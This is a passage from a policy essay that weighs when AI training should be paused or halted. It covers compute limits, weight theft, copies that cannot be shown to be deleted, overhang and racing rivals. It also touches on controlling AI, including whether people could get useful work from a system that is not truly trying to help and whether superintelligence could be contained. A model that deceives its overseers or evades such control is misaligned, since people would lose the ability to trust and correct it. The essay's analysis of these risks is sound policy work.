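The best reply is that some dangerous uses also need many chips. Barnett accepts that if a model becomes dangerous only after very long reasoning, it may have to run on a large cluster that governments already monitor. Monitoring those clusters would do little to stop a thief who needs only one good answer.

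### How long the advantage might last

Barnett gives no date by which governments will lose the ability to restrain training. He says there are no clear points of no return, and that governments may recognise one only after passing it. He writes that limits on compute would probably be unworkable if a single consumer GPU could train a dangerous model.

Suppose a dangerous model takes 100,000 H100s to train today, and training time stays the same. By a rough calculation, at the slowest rate of progress in training methods that he cites, 1,000 chips would be enough to train it in just over four years from now. That is few enough to escape detection by satellite. At the fastest rate he cites, 1,000 chips would be enough about 14 months from now.

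Governments could lose the advantage sooner if a country hides its chips or if developers learn to spread one training run over many small sites. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million of the world's 20 million frontier AI chips have no known owner. They cannot rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think the largest of these would be hard to hide.

Governments could preserve the advantage for longer by restricting research into better methods. Barnett thinks they would need to restrict it to hold AI back for more than a few months. Scher and colleagues agree, although they call such restrictions "normally a bad idea". The case for acting on training is therefore strong now, but whether it stays strong depends on these restrictions.

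### Many copies and no proof of deletion

Barnett argues that creating a catastrophically dangerous model is almost impossible to reverse, even if a company plans to delete any model that proves dangerous in testing. He says that training puts copies of the weights on many chips and in many checkpoints, that anyone with access can make another copy, and that nobody can yet prove to outsiders that every copy has been deleted.

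Even tamper-proof records of the whole training run might not show whether someone copied the model. An attacker can sometimes recover data from physical signals such as a chip's power use, and Barnett points out that the developer could do this more easily than an outsider. He recommends that governments monitor any developer that creates a dangerous model, but warns that someone may have taken a copy before the monitoring starts.

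Cryptography has not solved this problem. *ZK-APEX* (2025) describes a way for someone to prove, without revealing a model's weights, that they made it forget certain information. The proof covers the altered model, but an archived copy of the original may remain on the device. The paper does not address secure deletion, which it treats as a separate hard problem that often requires trusted hardware.

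A company that worries only about thieves has a reasonable reply, because it does not need to convince a foreign government that the copies are gone. If it trains on one restricted cluster, logs every checkpoint and destroys the drives afterwards, it can be fairly confident that it has deleted everything it held, though it can't be sure that nobody took a copy first. Under a treaty, these steps would not be enough, because a rival state would have to take the company's word that the copies were gone.

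Some developers may also create dangerous models deliberately. *Why we should regulate AI before development*, an article from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, notes that a developer might do this to improve its safety methods, much as virologists made the ferret viruses. The article recommends that governments decide in advance which systems are too risky to build. Such a rule would need exceptions for experiments that make a small, harmless model behave badly in order to study the behaviour.

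### Learning from a real model

The main argument for stopping later is that a pause is useful only if researchers can learn something during it, and they learn most from models that resemble the dangerous ones. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time could not deceive people or act on their own in any significant way. He compares studying their risks to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria.

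He thinks the situation has changed, and calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". In his view, an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it to work on alignment.

Real models may also persuade people who weren't convinced by forecasts. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic had mostly asked for transparency rules because it considered the risks too unclear for precise regulation. When Amodei called for mandatory tests in June, he cited the company's experience with Mythos Preview as evidence that transparency was no longer enough. OpenAI's accident at Hugging Face later helped convince him that the whole industry should slow down.

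But Amodei uses evidence from existing models to argue for delaying the next ones. His argument gives much less support to a company that already expects its next model to be dangerous and wants to train it anyway to confirm this.

Tests may also fail to settle the question, as happened with the H5N1 viruses. CFG warns that a model may show a dangerous ability only after release. The argument for stopping later is most convincing when a forecast is vague and the company can guard the model it trains.

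### The cost of a false alarm

People who want to stop later also argue that forecasts are unreliable, so a company that acts on them will cancel some harmless training runs and the public will lose the benefits of those models. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to 10 years.

Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, accepts part of this argument. He warns that premature rules could be badly designed and obstruct progress, but also that a mature science of AI risk could take decades to develop, and waiting for it could mean accepting high risk. He wants companies to try rough rules early and keep revising them.

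The proposals for a halt show how uncertain the right limit is. Koopmanschap and Barten list four that would ban large training runs outright, with limits from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. Scher and colleagues propose the lowest, which would forbid a new run the size of DeepSeek-R1, a model that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations and that anyone can already download. They deliberately set the limit low because they think one that is too high would do far more damage than one that is too low.

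They also reply that people could keep using existing models, so a halt would not take away the benefits AI already brings. It would delay future benefits, which is a minor loss if the delay lasts six weeks. But the halt they propose might last decades, and many people would die of diseases that better AI might have helped to cure. They admit that their plan gives up benefits, but consider the alternative worse.

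A company can weigh false alarms against theft with a simple formula. Let p be the chance that a planned run would produce a dangerous model, and t the chance that someone steals it if the company trains and shelves it. H is the harm the thief would do, and B is the benefit lost by cancelling a harmless run. Cancelling is better when

p × t × H > (1 − p) × B

Suppose a theft would do 50 times as much harm as cancelling a harmless training run. The table uses the invented theft risks from the earlier comparison, which are 8% in the main example and 40% when the thief is a major state.

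| Chance of theft after training | Cancel the run if the chance of a dangerous model is above |
|---|---|
| 8% | 20% |
| 40% | 5% |
| 100% | 2% |

The false-alarm argument is therefore much stronger for a company that can protect its models. If a run is 90% likely to be harmless, such a company should go ahead, while a company facing a major state should cancel. The formula leaves out accidents and misuse inside the company, which would be further reasons to cancel.

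### Help from the dangerous model itself

Amodei expects AI to be among the best tools for defending against careless or malicious uses of AI. On this view, attackers will eventually have models that are very good at finding software flaws, and defenders need equally good models first. Developers should therefore build such models and use them for defence, even if they never release them.

Scher and colleagues doubt that defenders could keep up. They expect a period when AI can carry out attacks but has not yet secured all the important systems. For some weapons, perhaps including biological ones, they think attack may continue to take fewer resources than defence.

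They are also sceptical of plans to have AI do the research needed to make AI safe. Early systems may not be good enough to solve the problem, and more capable ones would be more dangerous to build. People would also have to know that the system was trying to help, or be able to get useful work out of it even if it wasn't.

The argument is stronger for security than for alignment because security results are easier to check. If a model reports a software flaw, an engineer can try the attack, fix the software and try the attack again. Researchers may have no comparable test for a method that a model proposes for making its successor trustworthy. Even for security, a new model adds little while existing models are finding flaws faster than the company can fix them.

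### A larger jump when training resumes

A long pause before training could make the next model more dangerous. Chip factories and researchers would keep working, and developers could use all the accumulated chips and research in their first training run after the pause. People often call this build-up an overhang. The new model might be far more capable than the last one, with no intermediate models in which to spot dangers early.

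Barnett and colleagues cite a forecast that the world's computing power for AI will grow tenfold in two years. If methods also become three times as efficient each year, the first run after a two-year pause could have 10 × 9 = 90 times the effective compute of the last run before it. Without a pause, a company that trained a new model every six months would have reached the same level in four steps, each using about three times the effective compute of the one before.

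Anthropic's 2023 policy called for tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute. A company that made a 90-fold jump without testing would miss three of them, at four, 16 and 64 times the starting level. By the same arithmetic, a six-week pause would add only about 30%, so the risk of a large untested jump is a poor objection to Anthropic's current delay.

Developers could scale up in steps, starting with a training run four times the size of the last one and testing the resulting model before continuing. In a competitive market, though, each company would have a reason to skip steps, so a regulator or an agreement would probably have to impose them.

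Governments could also limit the build-up by stopping the production of new AI chips, as Barnett and colleagues describe. The possible jump after two years would then be ninefold, from better methods alone. Scher and colleagues would restrict research but leave existing chips in use. They acknowledge that a country that broke the treaty could then move quickly, whereas rebuilding the chip industry from nothing might take a decade or more. They accept this risk because removing the chips would also end the useful work that existing models do.

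A pause after training has the same problem if it lasts as long. Its one advantage is that researchers can study the shelved model in the meantime, though the model must be guarded. A company can also use either pause to prepare for the jump by building defences that match the model it will eventually train.

### Rivals who keep building

If one developer stops and its rivals continue, one of them will soon have an equally dangerous model, and a thief needs to steal from only one company. The developer that stopped will have lost its lead and made theft only slightly less likely. Anthropic now accepts a version of this argument in its policy. In his primer for the Carnegie Endowment, Karnofsky suggested that companies include an escape clause in case a less careful rival came close to overtaking them.

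Recent events give the argument some support. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, while Anthropic was putting off its next run. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China also paused but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, another country might catch up in a couple of years.

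Six months is still useful if a company is waiting for a more secure data centre. The leader's security also affects how far behind its rivals are. Karnofsky points out that careless actors could gain an advantage by stealing weights and running the models with few precautions. A company that trains ahead of its rivals but cannot stop them from stealing its weights may do the hardest part of their work for them. The race with China is therefore a weaker reason to train if the company cannot protect its weights from the Chinese state.

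Amodei also thinks responsible companies can influence the others, because they attract skilled staff and competitors copy their practices to recruit the same people. He calls this a "Race to the Top". OpenAI followed Anthropic in promising to admit independent evaluators, but no rival appears to have copied Anthropic's delay of a pretraining run. thezvi objects that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which encourages competitors to race as well.

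One company's pause is hard for its rivals to verify. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the run begin. The blog still accepts that the company delayed something, because a false statement in its stock market filing would carry legal risks. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that Anthropic said a pause would hold only if the leading developers joined and could credibly show they had slowed down. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told the magazine that he did not think this was a genuine call to slow down. Anthropic's later decision to delay a run on its own is some evidence against him, though six weeks is a small sacrifice.

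An agreement would solve more of the problem than a unilateral pause, but it would be hard to reach. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports Amodei's view that American companies would need an antitrust exemption even to discuss common limits. He compares an international speed limit on self-improving AI to the SALT treaties on nuclear missiles, and says it is right at the edge of what is possible.

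### Where the positions differ

The people in this debate disagree partly about how AI works and partly about which outcomes would be worst.

| Position | When to stop | Main factual claim | Main value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A halt (Scher and colleagues, Barnett) | Before anyone trains a catastrophically dangerous model, worldwide and perhaps for decades | Nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe or contain it | Even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable |
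| Conditional commitments (Karnofsky in 2024) | When tests suggest that a dangerous ability is near | Tests with a buffer can often give enough warning | Avoid severe harm without slowing useful AI unnecessarily |
| Slowing down (Amodei) | Long enough for safeguards to catch up, without a full pause | Companies can build AI safely if they take enough care | AI's benefits matter greatly, and authoritarian states must not get there first |
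| Opposition to legal limits (Le Pogam) | Not at the order of a regulator | The largest companies will end up writing the rules | Officials should not hold a kill switch over AI |

Conditional commitments can appeal to people who disagree about the facts. Karnofsky explains that someone who expects dangerous abilities soon will think the commitment brings strong protection soon, while someone who expects them much later will think it requires little more than some testing. But he doubts that such a commitment can ever be cautious enough for people who believe the danger is enormous and imminent, because tests will probably never completely rule out an ability. He has since moved away from specific commitments.

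Amodei objects that a full pause is both infeasible and undesirable. Whether all the important countries would comply is a question of fact, but whether a pause would be good if they did depends partly on how much risk one would accept for faster medical progress. thezvi therefore wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included all relevant parties, and suspects he would not.

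Amodei and thezvi also disagree about how far the United States is ahead of China. thezvi believes the lead is larger than Amodei does, so he is less worried that a pause would let China get ahead. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely. thezvi replies that Amodei has not explained why he thinks it can, or how he would find out if he were wrong. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* argues that Anthropic has understated both the risks of self-improving AI and the obstacles to controlling it.

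The dispute with Le Pogam is largely about whether to trust officials with so much power. Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse the power to track chips and researchers, and propose limiting that power by sharing control of it among several countries. But they are more afraid of what would happen without a halt. They expect that a private company would then build superintelligence with little public oversight, which could leave between one and ten people in control of it.
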